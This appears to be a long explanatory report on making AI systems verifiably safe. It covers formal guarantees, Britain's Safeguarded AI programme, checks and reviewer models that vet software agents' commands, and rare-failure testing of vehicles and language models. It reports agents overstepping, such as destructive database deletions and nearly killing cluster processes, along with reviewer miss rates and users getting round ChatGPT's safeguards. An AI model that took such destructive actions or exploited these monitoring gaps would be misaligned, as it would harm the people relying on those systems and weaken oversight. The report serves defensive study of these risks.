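Here a is the chance of wrongly permitting the load on the damaged line, b is the chance of wrongly refusing it on the healthy one, and δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two lines, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If δ is 0 and the operator wants a to be at most 1%, the check must refuse the load on a healthy line at least 99% of the time. If δ is 0.9, the check must still refuse it at least 9% of the time. A cleverer check cannot get below these limits, but the operator can inspect the lines beforehand, keep the load on every line light enough to be safe for a damaged one, or hand over to the backup.

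The guarantee covers one check on one path to the controls. If several companies' systems ran on the same grid, each with its own check, a new analysis would be needed, because each system's actions change the state that the others have to estimate.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from single machines to powerful general AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect everything relevant to safety. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that anyone can audit, such as a proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

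The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance. Society could then decide how much risk to accept and require developers to show that they are below that level. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also doubt that test results will hold in conditions that AI itself is changing.

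A shield has the same three components, but for a warehouse robot the world model covers only a floor and some shelves. For a general AI, the specification might have to define harm to a person and what counts as causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general, and suggest using several specifications at once in case one is wrong.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

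The largest practical attempt at this is a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave Dalrymple to run. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). In April 2025, nine British teams received funding to develop mathematical guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

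After AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, ARIA cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI for the work in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have the necessary skills. The programme moved £18 million into tools for building formal models and checking proofs. Two months later, Dalrymple said in an interview reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* that the science required to assume that AI systems are reliable was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure", and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the harm.

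Ammann then took over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser, and in May 2026 published a new plan. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and made cybersecurity the first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. By November 2026 it was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

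Starting with software makes sense because a program's behaviour is much easier to describe exactly than a grid's. Ammann cites an American military programme in which components with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. But the cancelled round would probably have been the main test of the original idea in the physical world. ARIA said it cancelled the round because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the decision is not evidence that such guarantees fail in practice. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and was undecided about another round of applications in 2027, the programme's final year.

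### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Critics think nobody can build the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that we have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology. Even with such rules, it argues, software would rarely have accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove anything strong about the real world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker points out that the function of much of our RNA is unknown, and calls the modelling that such proofs would need "so wildly past the state of the art". The speaker supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can substitute for other work on AI safety.

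Supporters reply that proofs about AI are already possible on a small scale. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the speaker describes a tool that extracts the method a neural network has learned for adding numbers, rewrites it as ordinary code and proves that it works for all numbers. He argues that the law should require quantitative safety limits for the most powerful AI, as it does for drugs. The tool helps people understand what a network computes, but it does not answer an objection about the world outside the computer. Better AI mathematicians will not answer that objection by themselves either. Ammann points out that when proofs become easy to produce, the guarantee depends on the specification and the assumptions, which people still have to examine.

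Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the model can be wrong in detail as long as it covers every relevant effect and, where possible, overestimates the danger. They cite bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4%. Engineers did this without fully understanding steel or wind, by combining a reasonable theory with wide margins. But margins work only when engineers know which quantities matter, so nobody can add one for an undiscovered biological mechanism.

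The criticism is therefore much stronger against a general guarantee that an AI will never harm anyone than against a limit on a tank's level or a line's load. Radiotherapy suggests how to handle the many useful cases in between. Nobody can calculate exactly how one patient's tumour will respond to treatment, so doctors decide what the dose should be, and the check covers only the dose, which can be predicted well from physics.

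Ammann proposes comparing the model's predictions with observations while the system runs, in case the model is wrong. Such a monitor could detect a neglected power line heating up faster than predicted and reduce the load before the line burns out.

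## Checking the actions of software agents

In this section, severe harm means the permanent loss of data, or the long failure of a service, that many people depend on. Checks on a software agent's commands have to rely on means such as written rules, a second AI model or a person, because no equation predicts whether deleting a database table is routine cleanup or a disaster. That depends on what the table holds, who needs it and what the user wanted. A safety filter on a water tank, by contrast, can use physics to predict what a pump will do.

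### One command from proposal to verdict

A language model produces only text. The program around the model finds a proposed command in that text and runs it, so an operator can add a check before the command runs. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) gives an example based on the Replit deletion. A user asks an agent to update the structure of a database and not to delete data without permission.

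1. The model proposes `DROP TABLE users`, which would delete the whole table of users.
2. The surrounding program holds the command and passes it to the check, along with context such as the user's request.
3. The check returns a verdict, which is to allow the command, ask a person or block it. Here it finds a destructive command and blocks it.
4. The program sends the reason back to the model, which proposes adding a column with `ALTER TABLE` instead. The check allows this and the program runs it.

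If the verdict is to ask, the program shows the user the exact command and waits. The real Replit agent also had an instruction not to delete anything, but nothing compared its commands with that instruction before they ran.

A check can itself crash or lose its connection to the model it consults. When this happens, the check described in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) sends the command to a person. But it allows any command that matches none of its rules, unless the operator chooses a stricter setting.

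### Rules that a program enforces

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for writing rules that a program can enforce. A rule names an event, a condition to test when the event occurs, and what to do if the condition holds. One example concerns a parent whose agent regularly sends money to a son called Bob:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
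enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the program asks the user about any transfer to somebody outside the family. The son gets his money without delay, and it doesn't go to a new colleague called Bob by accident. A similar rule could check every database command and block any that deletes a table.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). The share rises to 91% without two kinds of instruction for which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the risk. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false even though every instruction was risky. Testing a rule's condition took about 3 milliseconds, in tasks that took the agent 25 seconds.

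Rules also stopped a household robot agent from completing any of its dangerous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, it had completed up to 79% of them, depending on the hazard. The rules lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 59% to 54%. In eight driving scenarios, rules kept a driving agent within the law every time.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the results are weaker evidence about risks nobody has described. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules after seeing a tenth of the cases. Its rules flagged 87% of the risky code in the rest, but some protected only the folders named in the examples. A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

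RefineAct needs no standing list because a language model writes a plan for each user request, such as "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." Each step in the plan has a precondition, which must hold before the step, and a postcondition, which holds after it.

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the balance | None | The balance is known | None |
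| Transfer $500 to Alice | The balance is known | The transfer is complete | The user confirms |

In an example from Batole and colleagues, an agent should make a transfer only if the account balance exceeds $1,000. If the agent tries to make the transfer before checking the balance, a logic program blocks it and returns an instruction to check. The logic is dependable, but the plan it enforces may contain errors because a model wrote it. Here, the plan requires only that the balance is known, not that it exceeds $1,000. If the account held $600, the transfer would satisfy the plan, and only the user could stop it, by declining to confirm.

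In 144 tasks with simulated tools, RefineAct cut the share with a safety failure from 77% to 39% and raised the average helpfulness score from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. It added 20 seconds to tasks that had taken 34. It approved 51% of the 1,081 proposed actions outright, sent 27% back for revision, required confirmation for 21% and rejected about 1%. Batole and colleagues don't report how many of the actions it didn't approve outright were harmless. They also describe the agent's model as o1 in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another. If the agent used the stronger model only when RefineAct checked it, that would explain part of the improvement.

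A 39% failure rate is far too high for a last line of defence, even on tasks meant to provoke failures. One reason may be that the prototype can carry out the agent's last proposal anyway after three unsuccessful revisions. RefineAct also bans dangerous commands by matching text, so a ban on "DROP" would block a harmless query about a column called DROPOFF_TIME.

### Review by another model

A second model can consider context that a written rule ignores. AgentTrust combines 170 rules with an optional model, DeepSeek-V3, which reviews every action that the rules do not block. The more severe verdict applies. Yang tested AgentTrust on 300 scenarios, many of which have a similar but harmless counterpart, such as deleting a project's folder of downloaded code instead of the whole disk.

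| Check | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 88% | 0% | under 0.1 milliseconds |
| AgentTrust's rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 2 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.3 seconds |
| Rules and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1.5 seconds |

On a second set of 630 scenarios, the rules missed 6.4% of harmful actions. Adding the model cut this to 0.3% but raised the share of harmless actions flagged from 2.1% to 4.8%. Many of the extra alarms were for routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, because the model had no information about which servers were for testing. Yang wrote both the rules and the scenarios, and added rules when the second set exposed gaps, so the rules would probably miss more harmful actions if used at another company.

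He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, use a panel of models to review changes to cloud systems. The panel has two, four or seven members, depending on how much harm the change could do. The members run on different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer, and some roles can veto a change. In one illustration, an agent needs disk space and finds a backup folder called "active". It assumes the folder holds backups still being compiled and decides to clear it, but the folder holds the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so a check on permissions alone would let it through.

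He and Yu tested the panel on changes generated from templates, after setting some aside for calibration. It approved 0.3% of the unsafe changes, about 2 in 600 trials, and rejected 3.1% of the safe ones. An agent that reviewed its own proposals approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and a set of fixed rules approved 34.7%. Panels made up of copies of one model approved 21%, since copies tend to make the same errors. The median delay was between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds. These figures exclude scenarios where the evidence was too limited for a clear answer, which may be where a company most needs a check.

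Anthropic made auto mode, the reviewer in its coding tool Claude Code, the default for most subscribers in August 2026, and a later release made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go ahead without review. Most other actions go to a reviewer model, which first gives a quick yes or no and reasons at length only if the quick answer is to block.

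The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. An agent that makes a mistake usually has a plausible reason for it, as the PocketOS agent did when it assumed its deletion would affect only a test copy. Anthropic found that the reviewer did worse on overstepping actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its commands.

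On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the two stages together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick stage alone. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic gives no figure for the delay.

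These errors can be serious. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the reviewer stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs.

### False alarms when harmful actions are rare

A check with a low false alarm rate can still produce far more false alarms than real ones, because nearly all the actions it examines are harmless. Consider again an AI that performs a million risky actions a year, of which 100 are dangerous mistakes. Auto mode's reviewer, with a miss rate of 17%, would stop 83 of the 100. It would also block 0.4% of the other 999,900 actions, or about 4,000, so only one alarm in 49 would be real.

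| Check | Dangerous actions caught, out of 100 | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's reviewer | 83 | 4,000 | 49 |
| AgentTrust's rules | 95 | 23,000 | 240 |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | almost 100 | 31,000 | 310 |
| AgentTrust's rules and DeepSeek-V3 | 99 | 90,000 | 910 |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because auto mode's false alarm rate comes from everyday work, in which few commands look dangerous, while the others come from scenarios written to be hard. But the problem does not depend on the exact rates. For half of the alarms to be real, a check could flag at most one harmless action in 10,000, one-fortieth of auto mode's rate.

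How much this matters depends on who handles the alarms. If people do, 4,000 alarms a year means about eleven a day, with a real one every four or five days, and 90,000 means nearly 250 a day. Auto mode avoids most of this work by sending a blocked command back to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue. A false alarm then only makes the agent try again. The reviewer escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

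That limit matters because the risk grows with each attempt, as it does with any check that judges proposals one at a time. If the check misses 17% of dangerous commands and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three dangerous commands gets through is 43%.

### Confirmation by a person

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

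Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a product that works better unattended. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have read less carefully than someone looking after a live company database would. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

A check that only asks a person for approval fails whenever that person approves a dangerous command. Even if the check flagged every dangerous command, testers like these would approve about 86 in 100 of them, so q, the chance that nothing stops a dangerous mistake, would be about 0.86.

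Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the work could explain some of the gap.

People can also tire of permission requests and switch them off. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The designers of Auto GCAS worried that pilots would react the same way.

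Yet the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Users can judge a plan against what they want, and they see it before the work begins, whereas a request to run one command interrupts the work and often means little by itself. This suggests that operators should ask people fewer questions, and ones they can answer. Asking also takes time. He and Yu assume, without measuring it, that a review by on-call staff takes a median of 12 minutes.

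### When harm depends on what the user meant

Whether a software agent's action is harmful can depend on what the user asked for, whereas a tank overflows at 10 metres regardless of anyone's intentions. Deleting a database table, for example, is correct if the user requested it but may be a disaster if not. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests for this with 50 scenarios, each of which presents the same operation under four different sets of permissions. A check based only on the operation would give the same verdict all four times.

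Anthropic reports that when auto mode's reviewer missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

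The miss rate is much higher when requests are vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests whose scope was deliberately unclear and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Anthropic's 17% came from a different mix of requests, so the two figures don't conflict, and part of the gap may come from edits inside the project folder, which skip the reviewer. But the result suggests that the reviewer is weakest when agents are most likely to guess, because it reads the same vague request and only the user can supply the missing fact.

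Harm can also build up over several steps. Suppose an agent copies a company's backups to a cheaper server on Monday, closes that server on Tuesday because nobody seems to use it, and deletes the original backups on Wednesday because newer copies are supposed to exist elsewhere. Each step looks reasonable when checked alone, but together they leave the company with no backups. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the same problem in conversations, where a system can drift into harmful behaviour through replies that are acceptable one at a time. It argues that guardrails should track the whole interaction, as safety layers in robotics track a robot's path.

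The tank's filter handles sequences of actions easily because the water level reflects everything that has happened so far. Software has no equivalent quantity. AgentTrust includes a tracker that looks for seven known sequences of steps, such as disabling a protection and then deleting files in bulk. Yang found that removing the tracker changed none of the results, but the tests presented each action separately, so they could not show whether the tracker works.

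Another approach is to check a condition on the system's current state, however it got there. Checking that at least one usable backup exists would catch Wednesday's deletion. The sample change request from He and Yu includes a similar condition, but it counts backup volumes, so an agent could delete every file on a volume and still satisfy it. A person has to think of the right condition, as with the specification for a physical system.

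### Coarse rules for irreversible actions

These objections apply to checks that try to recognise harm in general. A rule such as "no agent may delete a live database" requires no judgement about what the user meant, because it forbids mistaken and sensible deletions alike. A user who wants the deletion does it personally. Auto mode has a few hard prohibitions of this type. Its reviewer should never approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks, and organisations can add their own prohibitions.

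Such rules also make false alarms easier to manage. Suppose that 500 of the million actions would delete live data, and that these include 20 of the 100 dangerous mistakes. A person who has to confirm all 500 would see about ten requests a week, and one in 25 would be a mistake. Someone who sees so few requests, with a wrong one every two or three weeks, has a reason to read them. The program can also make the person type the name of the database, which makes it harder to approve deleting the wrong one out of habit.

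The other 80 mistakes remain, and the operator has to be right that they can be undone. Ramnauth and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which guardrails can cover a broad range of behaviour weakly or a narrow range strongly. Most of what developers want to forbid falls outside the narrow range. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in plain language for Claude Code. Using a classifier, it estimated that the tool's built-in permission controls could enforce about 17% of these rules, and human checks suggested the true figure was lower. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns do not inspect.

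A coarse rule also has to catch the action itself, not just its usual wording. The Prisma command that emptied a developer's database in July would probably have passed a search for DROP, because Prisma deleted the data as a side effect. A rule on the database server would have caught it, since the server receives every deletion, whichever tool requests it.

Some businesses delete live data all day, for instance when customers close their accounts, so a person could not confirm each deletion. Waiting a few days before making each deletion permanent would protect against mistakes in many of these cases without judging intent, provided somebody notices the error in time. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

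## Searching for rare failures before release

Every safeguard described so far lets some mistakes through, so it helps if the AI makes fewer. Developers can search for dangerous mistakes before release and fix what they find, which lowers p, the chance that an action is a dangerous mistake. They can also use a careful search to estimate how large p still is. Severe harm here means a disaster such as a mid-air collision between airliners, or one flaw that makes a whole fleet of cars crash in the same situation.

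Ordinary testing runs the system on typical cases and counts the errors, which works badly when errors are rare. A system that fails once in a million uses has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, yet it may be used a million times on its first day. Measuring the failure rate takes far more tests than finding one failure. A count of random failures typically varies by about its own square root, so estimating the rate to within 10% takes about 100 failures. At one failure in a million, that requires about 100 million runs.

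Robustness testing therefore concentrates on unusual or difficult conditions, where failures are more likely. The main problem is knowing which conditions to choose.

### Tests built from known hazards

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the harms a system could do and work backwards to the situations that could cause each one. A car, for example, could collide with another that cuts in from the next lane, and the danger depends on the gap and the difference in speed. The engineers then write tests that cover the dangerous combinations of gap and speed difference.

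In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built tests of this kind from crash statistics and recordings of human driving. Their 14 situations include turning left across traffic and meeting a pedestrian who steps into the road. The collision types they cover account for 63% of the crashes reported in one Michigan county. For situations where another vehicle cuts in, the researchers took 11,701 real examples and graded each possible test by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out tests that no human driver could have passed.

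Researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in 14 situations. They ran each test three times and counted any collision as a failure. Autoware passed in 6 of the situations. It hit the pedestrian who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, but it crashed in under 3% of runs when turning left across traffic. The researchers also ran ten tests of a Tesla using Full Self-Driving on a real track, and it passed them all. But a car that crashed as rarely as Autoware did on left turns would have about a three in four chance of passing ten left-turn tests.

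Testers also need to report results separately for different conditions. Suppose a camera system misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in heavy rain. If 1% of driving is in heavy rain, the overall rate is about 1 in 9,000, which hides a thousandfold difference. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day. Applying this method to a system that detects people and vehicles on the road revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single rate did not show.

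Tests like these cover only the situations testers thought to list, which may be the wrong ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test list made up of unusual hazards would miss most of these crashes. This doesn't mean ordinary situations are riskier, because most driving is ordinary too.

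### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Adaptive stress testing leaves the choice of situations to an algorithm. The system runs in a simulator, where its surroundings normally change at random, for instance when another pilot turns or climbs. The algorithm chooses these changes instead and learns by trial and error which ones lead to failure. It tries to maximise a score for each run:

score = R (if the run ends in failure) − d (if it does not) + Σ log p(x)

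R is a large reward, and d measures how far the run was from a failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. The last term is the sum of the log probabilities of the changes x that the algorithm chose. The d term steers the search towards near misses, and the last term steers it towards likely paths. A crash that needs three changes with a probability of 1 in 10 each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it scores higher than a crash that needs one change with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Without the last term, the search would mostly return crashes that no system could avoid, such as an oncoming car swerving into the lane at the last moment.

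Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018) used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision 20 to 40 seconds ahead and tells them to climb or descend. The simulator was too complicated to control directly, so the algorithm chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators (*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, 2020).

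The group searched 100 encounters between two aircraft that started on courses likely to bring them close together. The algorithm found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Several happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond. In one, a pilot was instructed to climb, but by the time he acted his aircraft was below the other, so he climbed towards it. ACAS X then reversed the instruction, but too late for the pilots to avoid each other.

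The algorithm was searching for failures, so the 18% is not an accident rate. In large sets of ordinary simulated encounters, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. The search also doesn't show that the other 82 encounters are safe, since the algorithm may have missed a path to failure.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for cases where only the new system failed. They passed their findings to the developers, and the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The same comparison would suit a company replacing one AI model with another, because a model that is better on average may still fail where the old one did not.

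### Making rare failures common in simulation

Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failure but doesn't measure how often failures happen. Importance sampling does. Testers alter the simulation so that failures become common, and then correct for the alteration by giving each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ P(x)/Q(x), summed over the runs that failed

Here n is the number of runs, P(x) is the probability of run x in the ordinary simulation and Q(x) is its probability in the altered one. The table compares the two ways of estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to within 10%.

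| | Ordinary simulation | Altered simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in each run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Runs | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures expected | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Estimated failure rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

This saving requires the alteration to make every kind of failure more common by about the same factor. Suppose half of the real failures are rear-end crashes and half are roundabout crashes, and the altered simulation makes only the rear-end crashes common. Roundabout crashes still happen only once in a million runs. There is a 99% chance that 10,000 runs will include none, which gives an estimate of about half the true rate with no sign that anything is missing. In the other 1% of cases, one roundabout crash with a weight of 1/2 raises the estimate to about 50 times the true rate, which is why the method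 is still right on average.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) showed how much testing the method could save in traffic. A neural network controlled the surrounding cars in a simulation. These cars drove as people do nearly all the time, but at selected moments one made a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Most moments contain no danger and teach the network nothing, so the researchers removed them from the network's training data.

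On a simulated two-lane motorway, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs of 400 metres to measure the crash rate to within 30%. Testing with the altered traffic needed about 91,000. The car crashed in about 1 in 300 of the altered runs and 1 in 6 million of the ordinary ones, and after weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. The group also drove a real car on two empty test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. This took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

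In 2026 Liu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, applied the approach to whole trips through a simulated town. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware.Universe would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. Autoware is a research platform, and the researchers note that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

The laps also exposed faults nobody had known to test for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The group reported this, and the developers fixed it. At a junction, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn because it predicted a car facing a red light would drive on. Its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, a limitation already mentioned in its manual.

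### Where simulators differ from the world

A crash rate estimated in simulation can be wrong if the simulator is wrong, and more runs do not fix that. Liu and colleagues checked their simulator by having the simulated human drivers drive among themselves. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the real data, with a similar mix of crash types. This is good evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically around each other, but weaker evidence about how people would behave around a self-driving car. People may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they expect it to yield.

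The group also gave Autoware the true positions of the surrounding cars instead of making it work them out from its cameras, so the measured crash rate leaves out crashes caused by failing to see something. Zheng and colleagues warn that good results for one component do not show that the whole system works, because information and uncertainty can get lost between components.

Making traffic more dangerous can also make it less realistic. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) notes that many methods for provoking crashes rely on altered starting conditions or goals that researchers wrote by hand. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) adds that rare-event methods often assume simplified probability models, which limits how realistically vehicles interact. Repeating some of the simulated failures on a test track can show which are real,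 but it can't reveal failures the simulator couldn't produce.

### Training failures away

In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make the AI fail, and the developer adds those inputs to the training data with the correct response. The search then starts again on the retrained system.

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). A language model continued short stories, and a second model had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. With a strict threshold, the second model cut the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Contractors then looked for injuries it would miss, and the group retrained it on those examples. After retraining, the contractors took about twice as long to find another missed injury, 26 minutes instead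 of 13 with a special tool and 44 instead of 20 without it.

The retraining made failures harder to find, but a person could still find one in under an hour. The group also could not tell whether the retraining had helped with ordinary stories, because the failure rate there was already close to the lowest they could measure.

Training on the failures a search finds also makes that search less useful as a test. Suppose an AI fails in 100 different situations and the search can find 60 of them. If training removes those 60, the search will find nothing, although 40 remain. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping a second, different search whose results they never use for training.

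### Rare behaviour in language models

Because a language model's answers vary between attempts, testers may need to sample many answers to each question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Those requests are attempts at misuse, but a single test can miss a rare mistake in the same way.

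The group used importance sampling to measure such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity towards harmful answers, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The method also worked for measuring how often models make things up. But rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

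They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, too few to confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases. They collected a billion answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to get real examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000, such as swearing or switching language. They compared these with the examples that different methods produced.

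No method was both easy and accurate. Instructing or steering a model to misbehave took little effort, but the resulting examples did not closely resemble genuine ones, and the results hardly improved after about 100,000 model runs. Unrepresentative examples cause the same problem as the missing roundabout crashes. Training a model on genuine examples did as well after about a million runs and kept improving, but testers wanted to avoid having to collect those examples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes keeping the original model and sampling more from promising half-written answers, but describes the whole field as at an early stage.

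### Forecasting from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted failures that had not yet appeared in testing. For each test question, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, even if it was tiny. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they asked more questions, and found that it roughly followed a rule:

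−log p(n) = C × n^(−c)

Here p(n) is the probability of harm for the worst of n questions, and C and c are constants that the researchers fit to the ten worst questions in the test. The table shows an invented example with C = 13.5 and c = 0.176, using base-10 logarithms.

| Questions asked | Chance that the worst one produces harm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
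| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 questions would probably see no harm, but could still forecast that at least one of 100,000 questions would produce harm fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested this method mainly with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, while popular models answer billions a day. The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, which is least likely when a better model attracts new uses.

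### Replaying real use

OpenAI takes its test questions from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using tools. Hospitals do something similar when they run a new tool alongside their staff without using its output.

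After release, the group compared its forecasts with what the models did in real conversations. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts covered only some of these behaviours. On those, the usual test was right 54% of the time and the replays were right 92% of the time. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

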